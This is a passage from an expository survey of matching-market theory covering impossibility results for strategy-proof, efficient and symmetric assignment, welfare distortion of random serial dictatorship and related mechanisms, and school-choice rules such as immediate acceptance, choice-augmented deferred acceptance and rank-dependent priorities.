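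### Gale's conjecture and Zhou's theorem

In 1987 David Gale conjectured that no mechanism could be efficient and fair while also making honest reporting safe in small markets. Zhou (1990) proved a stronger version in *On a Conjecture by Gale about One-Sided Matching Problems*. With at least three people and an equal number of objects, no mechanism is strategy-proof, ex ante efficient and symmetric, where symmetric means that people who report the same utilities get the same expected utility.

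A mechanism can have any two of the three properties. The pseudo-market with equal budgets lacks only strategy-proofness, and random serial dictatorship (RSD) lacks only ex ante efficiency. A fixed serial dictatorship lacks only symmetry, at least when nobody is indifferent between objects.

Asking for utilities doesn't remove the conflict, because Zhou's theorem covers mechanisms that use any information about utilities. It requires ex ante efficiency, which is stronger than the ordinal efficiency required by Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem of 2001, but the 2001 theorem covers only mechanisms that use rankings.

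### Anno's proof

*Note on Gale's Conjecture in One-Sided Matching Problems* (Anno, 2024) gives a short proof, shown here for three participants, Ana, Ben and Cleo, and three objects, a, b and c, without priorities. Everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1. Suppose a mechanism is strategy-proof, ex ante efficient and symmetric.

Start with all three wanting only a, with utilities (1, 0, 0). By symmetry, each gets a with probability 1/3.

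Now suppose Cleo also attaches some value to c, so that her utilities are (1, 0, w) with w between 0 and 1. Nobody else cares about c, so efficiency requires that she get it whenever she doesn't get a. Her chance of a must stay at 1/3:

- It can't rise, because if it did, a Cleo who wanted only a would pretend to value c as well.
- It can't depend on w, because she would report whichever w gave her the highest chance of a.
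- It can't fall, because a Cleo with a tiny w gets almost nothing out of c. She would pretend to want only a and get it with probability 1/3.

Ana and Ben still have identical utilities, so they split the rest of a equally. The same argument applies if Ana then attaches a value v to b, because Ben and Cleo don't care about b. It also works if Ana changes first and Cleo second, so both keep their 1/3 chance of a. Ben, who still wants only a, gets what is left:

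| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (1, v, 0) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Ben (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Cleo (1, 0, w) | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

If Ben values b and Ana doesn't, their rows change places.

Finally, suppose Ana and Ben both value b, and Ana values it more. The table turns out to be the same as before:

1. Neither Ana nor Ben can have more than a 1/3 chance of a. Otherwise, someone in the same position who wanted only a would pretend to value b too.
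2. Ben can get equal chances of all three objects by claiming to want only a. An honest report gives him no more than a 1/3 chance of a, so it must give him at least a 1/3 chance of b, or he would lie.
3. Cleo never gets b. If she did, Ana or Ben would have some chance of c, and both sides would gain by trading.
4. Ana must have some chance of a. Without it she would have at most a 2/3 chance of b, and she would do better to claim that she wanted only a.
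5. Ana never gets c. There is some gamble between a and c that Ben finds exactly as good as b. Ana values b more, so she would rather have b than that gamble. If she had chances of both a and c, she could trade them to Ben for b and gain without hurting him.
6. Ana therefore gets b whenever she doesn't get a, and Ben gets b whenever she doesn't. So her chance of a equals his chance of b. The first can't be above 1/3 and the second can't be below it, so both are 1/3.
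7. Ben's chance of a must also be 1/3, because with any less he would do better to claim that he wanted only a.

So Ana gets b with probability 2/3 and Ben gets it with probability 1/3 because she values it more, however small the difference. Ben can therefore get her row of the table by claiming to value b slightly more than she does. If his true value for b is 0.5, this raises his expected utility from 0.5 to about 0.67, so the mechanism isn't strategy-proof.

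With more people, each extra person plays Cleo's role, with an object that only they value besides a.

### Weaker fairness does not help

The proof uses symmetry only to divide object a among people who want nothing else. Anno therefore replaces symmetry with a weaker condition. If several people all want only the same object, each must get it with probability at least 1/n, where n is the number of people, as long as the others leave enough of it. Even with this weaker condition, no mechanism is both strategy-proof and ex ante efficient.

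Symmetry and the equal division lower bound each imply the weaker condition. An organiser who wants to improve on equal chances for everyone must therefore give up either strategy-proofness or full ex ante efficiency. In exchange economies, where people trade divisible goods, a strategy-proof and efficient rule always gives everything to one person, although who that is can depend on people's preferences. Anno leaves open how unfair a strategy-proof and efficient mechanism has to be when it assigns objects by lottery.

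The proof relies on people who are indifferent between all but one or two objects, and on having as many objects as people. Restricting preferences can remove the conflict. Adamczyk, Sankowski and Zhang (2018), in *Efficiency of Truthful and Symmetric Mechanisms in One-sided Matching*, consider people who either like or dislike each object, as when workers mark the shifts they are willing to do. The organiser can find all the assignments that give the most people something they like and draw one at random. This mechanism is strategy-proof, symmetric and efficient. It may be impractical in a large market, because listing all these assignments can take far too long. But people who only like or dislike objects have no intensities to report, so we can learn little from this result about markets like the one with the three students.

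### What a truthful mechanism can still do with utilities

An organiser who insists on strategy-proofness and symmetry can still use utilities if she accepts some inefficiency. Her gain depends on what she measures. Adamczyk and colleagues study total utility when everyone's values lie between 0 and 1. If the best possible total for n people is k, RSD achieves an expected total of at least k²/(en), where e is about 2.72. For every whole number k up to n, there is a market in which no strategy-proof mechanism can do noticeably better than k²/n, even if it asks for utilities. By this worst-case measure, asking for utilities can improve on RSD by a factor of at most e.

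The reason is easiest to see when k is 1. Suppose everyone values the same object and no other. In a strategy-proof mechanism, a person's chance of getting it can't depend on how much they say they value it, or everyone would name the highest number. At least one of the n people therefore has at most a 1/n chance, and that person may be the only one who values the object highly.

Total utility can hide large losses for individuals. Abebe, Cole and colleagues (2019), in *A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching*, instead compare each person's expected utility with what she would get from the Nash bargaining solution, the table of probabilities that maximises the product of everyone's gains over equal chances. Changing the zero point or unit of someone's utilities doesn't change this solution, so the organiser never has to compare one person's numbers with another's.

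The organiser can't just use this table, because it is symmetric and ex ante efficient, and Zhou's theorem implies that people could gain by lying. Abebe and colleagues build on an earlier method by Richard Cole, Vasilis Gkatzelis and Gagan Goel that makes honesty safe by withholding part of each person's share:

1. Find the table that maximises the product of everyone's utilities.
2. For each person, work out the product of the others' utilities in this table, and divide it by what that product would be if she weren't there. The result is a fraction f, which is smaller the more she gets in other people's way.
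3. Give her only the fraction f of her chances in the table.

The withheld share works like a payment. A participant's expected utility is f times her utility in the table. This equals the product of everyone's utilities, including hers, divided by a number she can't affect. She therefore does best when the product is as large as possible, and reporting honestly makes the organiser maximise the true product. If three people want only the same object, the table gives each of them a 1/3 chance. If one of them left, the others would each have a 1/2 chance, so f is (1/3 × 1/3)/(1/2 × 1/2) = 4/9, and each person gets the object with probability 4/27. However many people there are, f is never below 1/e, or about 37%.

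The drawback is that withheld chances leave people without a place while places stand empty, which is unacceptable for housing or schools. Abebe and colleagues solve this by serving half of the people at a time:

1. Draw half of the people at random.
2. Apply the withholding method to them, using all the objects and counting only utility gains over equal chances.
3. Give each of them half of the resulting chances, and fill up the rest of her lottery with equal chances of every object.
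4. Repeat with the people and the shares that remain. When fewer than four people are left, divide everything equally among them.

There are always enough places left. Halving the chances in step 3 leaves at least half of every object. Each person needs at most 1 − 1/(2e), or about 0.82, of a place to fill up her lottery. Half of the people are in the draw, so together they need at most about 41% of the places.

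Participants still do best by reporting their utilities truthfully. A participant's report doesn't affect when her turn comes or what remains by then. On her turn, she gets the value of equal chances plus half of what the withholding method would add, and her report affects only the second part.

The mechanism guarantees each person at least 1/(4eρ) of her expected utility in the Nash bargaining solution, assuming she values her worst object at zero or more. The 4 arises because she has at least an even chance of being in the first draw and, if she is in it, gets each object with half the probability she would have under the withholding method. The e comes from the withholding. The ρ allows for the odd possibility that a person does worse in the bargaining solution when some of the others leave.

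Abebe and colleagues show how that can happen with three people and three objects:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Third person | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Maximising the product of these utilities gives A to the first person, B to the second and C to the third, so the second person's utility is 2. If the third person leaves, C becomes available as a fallback for the second person. The product is then highest when the first two people each get B with probability one half, and the second person's expected utility falls to 1.5.

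In specially constructed markets, ρ can grow without limit, though more slowly than any fixed power of the number of people. In all the markets that Abebe and colleagues tested, it was at most 1. When ρ is 1, the guarantee is 1/(4e), or about 9% of the benchmark. This is low, but it doesn't fall as the market grows, whereas no mechanism that uses only rankings can guarantee more than 1/(n − 1).

A better worst-case guarantee doesn't mean better results in ordinary markets. Someone in the first draw gains at most half as much over equal chances as she would under the bargaining solution for her group. The mechanism also doesn't help the three students, because with fewer than four people it gives everyone equal chances. It is still unknown whether any strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee everyone a fixed fraction of the benchmark in every market.

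## How much welfare rankings can lose

When three students all rank the schools a, b, c, and have utilities of (4, 1, 0), (4, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0), equal chances at each school give them a total expected utility of 5. Giving a to one of the first two students and b to the third raises the total to 6, the highest possible. A mechanism that uses only rankings and treats equals equally can't do better than 5, so the best total in this market is 1.2 times the most that such a mechanism can achieve.

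Computer scientists measure this loss with a mechanism's distortion, which is the largest ratio, over all the utilities people might have, of the best achievable total utility to the expected total the mechanism delivers when people report truthfully. A distortion of 1 would mean that nothing is lost. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced the term in 2006 for voting rules.

### Putting people on one scale

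Adding up utilities requires a common scale. Suppose n students all rank the same school first, it has one seat, and one of them values it a million times as much as anyone else does. The rankings don't show which one. Any lottery gives at least one student a chance of 1/n or less, and she may be the one who values the school most, so the distortion is at least about n. Without a lottery, she may not get the seat at all, and the distortion can grow without limit as the value she places on it rises.

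Researchers therefore rescale everyone's utilities before adding them. Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014), in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings*, use the two standard conventions. Under unit range, each person's best school is worth 1 and their worst is worth 0. Under unit sum, each person's values are nonnegative and add up to 1.

Each convention is an assumption about how much each student's wishes count. Suppose student 2 already has b, and students 1 and 3 compete for a, with the loser getting c. Under unit range, either student would gain 1 from getting a instead of c, so the total is the same whoever wins. Under unit sum, student 1 would gain 0.8 and student 3 would gain 0.6, so the total is higher if student 1 wins.

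Some economists reject any welfare measure that adds up different people's utilities. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning", while John Harsanyi argued in 1955 for adding them up. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) recount this dispute in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, along with Arrow's more specific complaint about scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1. Suppose a district opens a music school that Sam would hate and another student loves. No efficient assignment would send Sam there, but the school now sets the zero on his scale. The differences between the schools he might actually get therefore shrink, and his preferences count for less in the total.

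### The worst case on a common scale

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that the distortion of random serial dictatorship (RSD) grows in proportion to √n under both conventions. They also proved that no other mechanism based on rankings, strategy-proof or not, has a lower order of growth.

Here is a slightly simplified version of their unit-range example, with 100 students and 100 single seats. Everyone ranks the schools in the same order. Each student regards some of the top schools as worth nearly 1 and all the others as worth nearly 0:

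| Student | Schools worth nearly 1 | Expected utility with equal chances | Utility in the best assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The top school | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2 | The top 2 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 3 to 10 | The top 3, the top 4, and so on to the top 10 | 0.03 to 0.10 | 1 each |
| 11 to 100 | The top school | 0.01 each | 0 |
| Total | | 1.45 | 10 |

The best assignment gives student 1 the top school, student 2 the second, and so on up to student 10, for a total of 10. A mechanism that receives 100 identical rankings can't identify these ten students. If it treats equals equally, every student has the same chance at each school and the expected total is 1.45, which is lower by a factor of 6.9. If it favours certain students, they may be the wrong ones. With 10,000 students, 100 of whom like progressively more schools in the same way, the factor is about 67.

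RSD never does much worse than this. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues first show that only markets with values near 0 or 1 matter, because a mechanism that ignores the numbers does worst at the extremes. The rest of the argument is a count, given here with rougher numbers than theirs:

1. If the best total is k, then k students can each get a seat worth nearly 1 to them.
2. Each turn in RSD removes at most two students from this group, the one who chooses and one whose seat she takes.
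3. During the first k/4 turns, at least k/2 of the group are still waiting with their seats free. Each of these turns therefore goes to one of them with probability at least k/(2n), so the expected total is at least k²/(8n).
4. The total is also at least 1, because the first student always gets her favourite.

The distortion is therefore at most k and at most 8n/k. For any k, the smaller of these bounds is at most √(8n), or about 2.8√n.

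Under unit sum, a bad example has 100 students in ten groups of ten. The members of a group share a ranking, and each group has a different favourite school. One member of each group values almost nothing but the group's favourite. The other nine spread their value evenly over all ten groups' favourites, at about 0.1 each. Giving each favourite to the student who values it most yields a total of about 10. A mechanism that can't distinguish the members of a group gives those ten students an expected total of about 1, and the other ninety can add at most about 1 more.

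*A Few Queries Go a Long Way* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2020) shows that without a lottery, the best possible distortion under unit sum grows in proportion to n². A fixed serial dictatorship achieves this growth rate, because the first student gets a school worth at least 1/n to her and the best total can't exceed n.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues also prove that a strategy-proof mechanism can't improve on order √n distortion by asking for utilities, though it can do slightly better in a small market. With three students and unit-range utilities, RSD's distortion is 1.5, the lowest possible for a mechanism that uses only rankings. The worst case is close to the familiar example, with one student at (1, nearly 1, 0) and two at (1, nearly 0, 0). The best total is about 2, while RSD gives the students equal chances and a total of about 4/3.

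Their alternative draws a random order, but the first student gets a lottery instead of a free choice. If she reports that her middle school is worth α, her chances of her first, second and third choices are

- (6 − 2α³)/8,
- (1 + 3α²)/8,
- (1 − 3α² + 2α³)/8.

The second student then picks from the two remaining schools. The first student maximises their expected utility by reporting honestly, and no one else's reported intensities affect the outcome. In the example, this raises the expected total utility from 1.33 to 1.46. The distortion over all three-person markets falls from 1.5 to 1.43.

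### Measures without an agreed scale

Abebe and colleagues avoid choosing a scale by judging each person's result against what the Nash bargaining solution would give her.

RSD can do very badly on this measure. Suppose one of ten students wants only the top school, while each of the other nine values it at 1 and a school of their own at just under 1. Whoever chooses first takes the top school, so the student who wants only that school gets it with probability 1/10. The bargaining solution gives it to her with probability close to 1 and sends the others to their own schools, where they lose almost nothing. RSD therefore gives her only about a tenth of her benchmark utility. Yet total utility under RSD is about 9.1 out of 10, so a measure based on totals would barely reflect her loss.

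A small change makes the example work against every mechanism based on rankings. Give the student who wants only the top school a second choice of her own, worth almost nothing to her, and add a tenth student who is happy with any school except the top one. The first nine rankings then have the same form, so they don't show which student values almost nothing but the top school. At least one of the nine has at most a 1/9 chance of getting it, and she may be that student. With n people, someone can therefore get as little as 1/(n − 1) of her benchmark. The truthful mechanism by Abebe and colleagues, which uses utilities, has a much better guarantee.

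This benchmark also has limits. If everyone wants one school and is indifferent among the rest, it gives them all an equal chance of getting in, even if some people would say they care far more than others. The bargaining solution doesn't depend on anyone's zero point, but the ratio used to measure the shortfall does.

Gonczarowski and Segev instead derive the scale from six conditions. For example, a change that helps someone and harms nobody must reduce measured inefficiency, people's names must not matter, and the inefficiency of a lottery must be the average over its outcomes. They prove that only one measure meets all six, apart from the choice of unit. This measure scales each person's utility from 0 for her worst place in any Pareto-efficient assignment to 1 for her best. The inefficiency of an outcome is the highest possible average utility minus the actual average. The music school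 no longer affects Sam's scale, because no efficient assignment gives it to him.

On this measure, RSD's loss is at most ln 2, about 0.69, while every mechanism based on rankings loses at least 1/2 − 1/n in some market. A market of ten students with identical rankings illustrates the second bound. Suppose the first student values only the top school at nearly 1, the second values only the top two at nearly 1, and so on through the ninth, while the tenth has the same values as the first. The best total is about 9, but giving every student an equal chance at each school yields an expected total of about 4.6, an average loss of about 0.44 per student. The lower bound approaches 1/2 as the market grows. So across markets of all sizes, no other mechanism based on rankings can have a worst-case loss more than about 28% below RSD's.

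The measure still trades one person's loss against another's, at a rate set by the six conditions. It also differs from distortion in which markets it counts as bad. In the market with 100 students, the best possible total was 6.9 times the actual one, but the average loss was about 0.09 because most students could not have got anything they valued.

How well the probabilistic serial mechanism (PS) does also depends on the measure. For total utility, its worst-case loss grows like √n, as RSD's does. In the bad unit-range market, everyone submits the same ranking, so both mechanisms give everyone the same chances and the better efficiency of PS makes no difference. But Garg and colleagues prove that PS always comes within a factor of ln n + 1 of the highest possible geometric mean of people's utilities, or about 5.6 for 100 people. This guarantee is for the group, so one person may still do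 far worse than her bargaining benchmark. If the organiser knows the utilities, a fast algorithm can find an envy-free table within a factor of about 1.44 of Pareto efficiency for any number of people.

These losses matter only to an organiser whose goal depends on how strongly people prefer one option to another. Pycia and Ünver's *Ordinal Simplicity and Auditability in Discrete Mechanism Design* shows that a mechanism uses only rankings if it is group strategy-proof or if it maximises an Arrovian social welfare function, a way of ranking outcomes in the tradition of Arrow's theory. An organiser who insists on either property therefore loses nothing more by not asking for utilities. This doesn't justify RSD, though, because groups can gain by misreporting under it.

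*Efficient Random Assignment with Cardinal and Ordinal Preferences* finds that pseudo-markets, which use utilities, can fall short of the highest total utility even when everyone is honest, as can mechanisms that ignore intensities. In the market of three students, one set of clearing prices gave a total of 6, but another gave only about 5.56.

### What a few numerical questions can add

Between a full list of utilities and a bare ranking, the organiser can collect rankings and then ask each person for a few numbers. Amanatidis and colleagues studied this in 2020. Their simplest method works like this for 100 people:

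1. Ask each person how much her favourite school is worth.
2. Search down her ranking for the last school worth at least a tenth as much. Each question halves the remaining list, so about seven are enough.
3. Count every school down to that point, apart from the favourite, as worth a tenth of the favourite. Count the rest as worth nothing.
4. Choose the assignment with the highest total on these rough values.

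The rough values for schools above the cut-off are too low by a factor of at most ten. Each person values every school below the cut-off at less than a tenth of her favourite, so ignoring those schools lowers the group's total by at most ten times the highest value anyone puts on a favourite. The algorithm can always secure that value by giving one person her favourite. The best total is therefore at most 20 times what the algorithm achieves, or 2√n times in general.

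More cut-offs give a better result. If the number of questions grows in proportion to (log n)², the distortion stays below a constant however many people there are. No algorithm can achieve that with a fixed number of questions, since k questions leave a distortion of at least order n^(1/k)/k. The guarantees keep the same order even if people's answers are off by a constant factor, which matters because people find such questions hard.

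Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice*, then showed that two questions per person are enough for order √n. The first again concerns her favourite. The second concerns the school she would get in a serial dictatorship if every school had √n times as many seats. The algorithm then maximises the total of the values given in the answers.

With 100 people and ten pretend seats per school, at most ten people are asked about the same school. At most ten schools can fill up, so in any real assignment at most ten people get a school they like better than the one they were asked about. This limits how much utility the algorithm can miss, whether people get schools they like more or less than that one. The best total utility is therefore at most 1 + 2√n times the algorithm's, or 21 times here. With only one question per person, no algorithm can guarantee a ratio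 better than order n.

These algorithms need neither lotteries nor rescaling, but in effect they assume that everyone already reports values on a common scale, which Arrow disputed. They are also not strategy-proof, because a student can gain by naming an enormous value for her favourite.

Asking students how much they value each school would not prevent this loss. If every student wants the same school and no other, a strategy-proof mechanism has to ignore how much each says it is worth. Its distortion is therefore at least n unless values are rescaled, in which case the √n limit applies.

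| Procedure | Information used | Order of distortion | Values rescaled? | Strategy-proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed serial dictatorship | Rankings | n² | Yes, unit sum | Yes |
| RSD | Rankings | √n | Yes | Yes |
| PS | Rankings | √n | Yes | No |
| Two-question algorithm | Rankings and 2 values each | √n | No | No |
| Repeated searches | Rankings and about (log n)² values each | Constant | No | No |

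### Choosing among stable matchings

In two-sided matching, the organiser may want the stable matching with the highest total utility for both sides. In *The Distortion of Stable Matching*, Filos-Ratsikas and Kalantzis (2026) compare algorithms with this matching rather than with the best matching of any kind, because the latter can have arbitrarily many times the total utility of any stable one.

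The earlier market of two doctors and two hospitals has two stable matchings, one that suits the doctors and one that suits the hospitals. Suppose each doctor values their favourite hospital at 0.01 and the other at 0, while each hospital values its favourite doctor at 1 and the other at 0. Deferred acceptance (DA) with doctors applying gives a total value of 0.02, and the other stable matching gives 2. If the doctors' and hospitals' values were swapped, the rankings would be the same, but the other matching would be the worse one. Every algorithm that uses only rankings and no lottery therefore has unlimited distortion.

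Tossing a coin to decide which side applies reduces the distortion to 2. Doctors do at least as well when they apply as in any other stable matching, and hospitals do at least as well when they apply. The total welfare of the two versions therefore adds up to at least that of the best stable matching, so their average is at least half of it. No algorithm that uses only rankings can achieve a distortion below 2.

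With the coin toss, doctors are no longer guaranteed to do best by ranking truthfully. Dev gains by declaring Valley unacceptable if the hospitals apply and loses nothing if the doctors do, so he has a reason to lie before the toss.

One question per person also achieves a factor of 2 without a lottery. Going below 2 takes a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to log n. If the organiser has to fix all the questions in advance, the number grows in proportion to n. The proof uses markets with n stable matchings in which only one doctor and one hospital care about the result. Each of the two values partners at 1 down to some point in the ranking and at 0 below it, and the algorithm has to search for that point.

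### Typical markets

A worst-case bound is a poor guide to the loss in an ordinary market. The example with 100 students needs ten with a particular pattern of values and ninety others with the same ranking as those ten. Results for random preferences are much better. If everyone's values are independent draws from one distribution, RSD's average loss stays below a constant factor in markets of any size, according to earlier work cited in *The Distortion of Prior-Independent b-Matching Mechanisms* (Caragiannis, Gkatzelis and Homrighausen, 2026).

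Caragiannis and colleagues let each person's values come from a different distribution, unknown to the organiser. They assume only that each person is equally likely to favour any of the objects. The best possible ratio of expected totals is then e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, in markets of any size. When each person needs one object, their mechanism asks only for favourites and gives everyone at least a 63% chance of getting theirs.

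To see why rankings can't do better, suppose that each of n people values each object at 1 with probability 1/n² and at 0 otherwise. About one person in n values anything, and that person ranks the valued object first. Someone who knew the values could nearly always give these people what they value, for an expected total of about 1. The organiser sees only the rankings, in which the n favourites are spread at random across the objects. About 37% of the objects are nobody's favourite, so at most about 63% of people can get theirs, and the best expected total is about 0.63.

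Under their mechanisms, honesty is a person's best policy only on average, given that the others' preferences are random and truthfully reported, so the mechanisms are not fully strategy-proof. The assumption about favourites also rules out the case where rankings lose the most, which is when many people want the same few places, as Boston's applicants did. *Measuring the Welfare Gains from Cardinal-Preference Mechanisms in School Choice* (Eraslan, Fox and He, 2026) estimates that in Seattle the best use of intensities would improve on PS by the equivalent of moving 5.3 percentage points of the average student's chances from the worst school to the best.

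## Mechanisms that reward strong preferences

Under deferred acceptance (DA) with a lottery, the three students who all rank the schools a, b, c each have an expected utility of 5/3, although another allocation would give each of them 2. Immediate acceptance (IA) can reach that allocation because ranking a school first raises a student's chance of getting in.

Students 1 and 2, with utilities (4, 1, 0), do best to rank a first whatever the others do. If student 3, with utilities (3, 2, 0), also ranks truthfully, the result is the same as under DA. If she ranks b first instead, she is certain to get it because nobody else ranks it first, and students 1 and 2 compete only with each other for a. Her false ranking raises everyone's expected utility to 2.

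### A general result and its proof

In the 2011 version of their paper, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues proved a general result for markets like this one, where all students rank the schools the same way, the schools have no priorities, and a fair lottery breaks ties. They assumed that each student knows her own utilities and the distribution from which everyone's utilities are drawn. In any equilibrium of IA where students with the same utilities behave alike, every student's expected utility is at least as high as under DA.

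The proof imagines a student who copies the crowd:

1. Under DA, everyone submits the same ranking, so each of n students has a chance of q/n at a school with q seats.
2. In an equilibrium of IA, no seat stays empty while a student goes without one, because she could have applied for it.
3. Suppose a student draws a set of utilities at random from the distribution and submits the list that someone with those utilities would submit. Her chances are then those of the average student. Since all the seats fill, she has a chance of q/n at a school with q seats, exactly as under DA.
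4. In equilibrium, her own list is at least as good for her as any other way of choosing one, including copying the crowd. So she does at least as well as under DA.

The gain can be zero for some students. Suppose each of three students independently has utilities (4, 1, 0) with probability 2/3 and (3, 2, 0) with probability 1/3, and knows only her own. In equilibrium, students with (4, 1, 0) always rank a first, and students with (3, 2, 0) rank b first 60% of the time. Students with (4, 1, 0) expect about 1.87, but students with (3, 2, 0) expect 5/3, the same as under DA. Ranking b first is risky here because another student may do the same. Student 3 gained in the original example because she knew that nobody else would rank b first.

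### What the result leaves out

The proof fails when schools give some students priority, because a student who lives far from a school can't get the same chances as one who lives next door. According to Che and colleagues, Troyan showed in 2012 that some students may then do worse under IA than under DA. IA still does better than every strategy-proof mechanism when judged before students learn their utilities. Nobody knows how far a similar result holds when students rank the schools differently.

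The result also depends on the lottery taking place after students submit their lists. Haluk Ergin and Tayfun Sönmez proved in 2006 that if students know one another's preferences and the complete priority orders, no equilibrium of IA is better for anyone than truthful DA. In such an equilibrium, no student can want a seat held by someone with lower priority, because she could have taken it by ranking that school first. The outcome is therefore stable, and DA gives every student the best school she can have in a stable assignment. With no lottery left, students can't give up a chance at one school for a better chance at another, so the strength of their preferences no longer matters.

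Real families may not play equilibrium strategies, but this need not hurt the less sophisticated ones. If students 1 and 2 simply rank truthfully, student 3's misreport still helps them by leaving school a to them. When schools have priorities, however, one family's strategy can deprive an honest family of its place, as Ben's deprived Ana of hers.

If everyone ranked truthfully, which IA discourages, IA would also place students higher on their lists than DA. Mennle and Seuken (2014), in *Trade-offs in School Choice*, prove that whenever one of the two mechanisms gives at least as many students one of their top k choices for every k, that mechanism is IA. In one of their markets, with four students and four seats, IA gives an average of 2 students their first choice and 3 students one of their top two, compared with 1.67 and 2.67 under DA with a single lottery.

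### Students with somewhere else to go

Che and colleagues also object that IA favours students with good outside options. Suppose student 3 could go to a private school worth 1.5 to her, which she prefers to c. Ranking b first still gives her 2, but ranking truthfully now gives her equal chances of a, b and the private school, worth (3 + 2 + 1.5)/3, or about 2.17. So she ranks a first, and students 1 and 2 fall back from 2 to 5/3 each. Any outside option worth more than 1 has this effect.

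In that example, IA only loses its advantage over DA, but it can also leave students without a private option worse off than under DA. Suppose all three students have utilities (3, 2, 0), and only student 3 has the private school. She ranks a first. Students 1 and 2 would each like to be the only one to rank b first, but if both do, one of them ends up at c. In the equilibrium where students 1 and 2 use the same strategy, each ranks b first 40% of the time.

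| | DA | IA |
|---|---|---|
| Student 3's chance of a | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Student 3's expected utility | 2.17 | 2.34 |
| Expected utility of each of the others | 1.67 | 1.60 |

Student 3 doesn't want a any more than the others do. She gets it more often because she can afford to lose.

### A truthful ranking and a target school

A mechanism could keep the honest ranking and collect information about intensity separately. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda (2015), in *Expanding "Choice" in School Choice*, propose choice-augmented deferred acceptance, which works as follows:

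1. Each student submits a ranking and names one target school.
2. The organiser draws two random orders of all the students.
3. Each school orders students by its real priorities. Where these tie, students who targeted the school come before those who did not. The first random order ranks the targeters among themselves, and the second ranks everyone else.
4. The organiser runs DA with these orders.

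In the three-student example, everyone ranks a, b, c. Students 1 and 2 target a, and student 3 targets b. All three apply to a, which keeps student 1 or student 2. The two rejected students then apply to b, which takes student 3 because she targeted it, and the remaining student gets c. Each student's expected utility is 2, as under IA, but no one has to submit a false ranking.

The ranking stays strategy-proof because, once students have named their targets, nothing they do affects the order at each school, and the rest is ordinary DA. The choice of target is not strategy-proof, since a student's best target can depend on what other students target. If students 1 and 2 both target a, student 3 gets 2 by targeting b and only 5/3 by targeting a. If student 2 targets b instead, student 3 expects 1.5 from targeting a and only 1 from targeting b, because the two must draw lots for b.

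Bad guesses do less damage than under IA. A target only breaks ties between students with equal priority under the policy, so nobody loses a seat to someone with lower priority. Without ties, the mechanism is the same as DA. In a model with very many students and no priorities, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues find that their mechanism leaves students with no mutually beneficial trades within a larger set of schools than DA does.

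The outside-option objection still applies. With a private school worth 1.5, student 3 would target a, and everyone would be back to equal chances.

An organiser could instead ask students to compare improvements, for example whether moving from b to a matters more to them than moving from c to b. *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities* (Gerasimou, 2026) uses the answers to adjust the result of random serial dictatorship. When two people prefer the same object of a pair, it should go to the one who ranks that improvement higher among her own improvements. In the three-student example, this test always gives b to student 3, because moving from c to b matters more to her than moving from b to a, while the reverse is true for students 1 and 2. People still have no reason to lie about their rankings, but they may gain by lying about how they compare improvements.

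### Rewarding students for a high ranking

Many admission systems give students an advantage at schools they rank highly. Taiwan deducts points from a student's score at a school according to its position on her list, and then runs DA. If the deduction were two points per position, a student with 90 points who ranked a school third would have 86 there and lose to a student with 87 who ranked it first. If the first student had no real chance at her first two choices, she would do better to leave them out. In Germany's 2010–11 admissions, 11 of the 34 universities offering medicine considered only applicants who had ranked them first. England has banned a similar rule for its schools.

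A district might hope to design the reward so cleverly that honesty remains safe. Eguchi (2026), in *The Limits of Rank-Dependent Priorities in School Choice*, proves that this is impossible under two conditions:

- **Rank monotonicity:** if a student has higher original priority at a school than another student and ranks it at least as high, she stays ahead.
- **Stability under the adjusted priorities:** nobody prefers a school that has an empty seat or has taken someone with lower adjusted priority.

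Any strategy-proof mechanism that meets both conditions always gives the same result as DA with the original priorities. This holds however complicated the rewards are, even if a student is helped only when nobody else ranks the school first.

Suppose such a mechanism sometimes differs from DA. Nothing strategy-proof can improve on DA for everyone, so at some set of rankings a student, say Ana, prefers the school DA would give her to the one she gets. Call that school North. The proof then runs as follows:

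1. Ana submits a list with only North on it. DA still gives her North. The mechanism must leave her without a place, or she would have gained by shortening her list.
2. By stability, students with higher adjusted priority fill North. Ana ranks North first, so none of them can have overtaken her by ranking it higher. They must all have had higher original priority.
3. DA gives one of North's seats to Ana, so it places at least one of these students, say Ben, elsewhere. Since he has higher priority than Ana at North, DA must give him a school he likes better. Ben therefore also does worse under the mechanism than under DA.
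4. Ben now submits a list with only his DA school on it, and the argument starts again. It finds a new student every time, because each one it finds still has at least two schools on her list. But the number of students is finite, so the argument ends in a contradiction.

The theorem also covers a district that uses eagerness only to break ties between students with equal main scores, as long as it treats the criterion that breaks any remaining ties as a real priority.

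Top trading cycles is strategy-proof and differs from DA, so it must violate one of the two conditions. Rank monotonicity matters because without it, almost any mechanism can be described as DA with adjusted priorities. Eguchi shows that DA can reproduce any Pareto-efficient mechanism if we move the students whom that mechanism admits to the top of each school's order.

### What a planner could gain with known utilities

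Echenique and Pereyra (2026), in *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Assignments with Endogenous School Priorities*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. Their model has very many students and no original priorities. Students with the same ranking also have the same utilities, which the planner knows. She chooses a lottery for each possible ranking so that reporting truthfully gives each student at least as much expected utility as reporting any other ranking.

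The first case is DA with a separate lottery at each school, where every school has a cutoff, the lowest lottery number that gets a student in. When every cutoff excludes some students but not all, this mechanism is optimal only if the planner doesn't care which students fill each school. Otherwise the planner can improve on it, because each student strictly prefers the admission chances she gets by ranking schools honestly to those she would get by lying. The planner can therefore move small amounts of probability between students without tempting anyone to lie.

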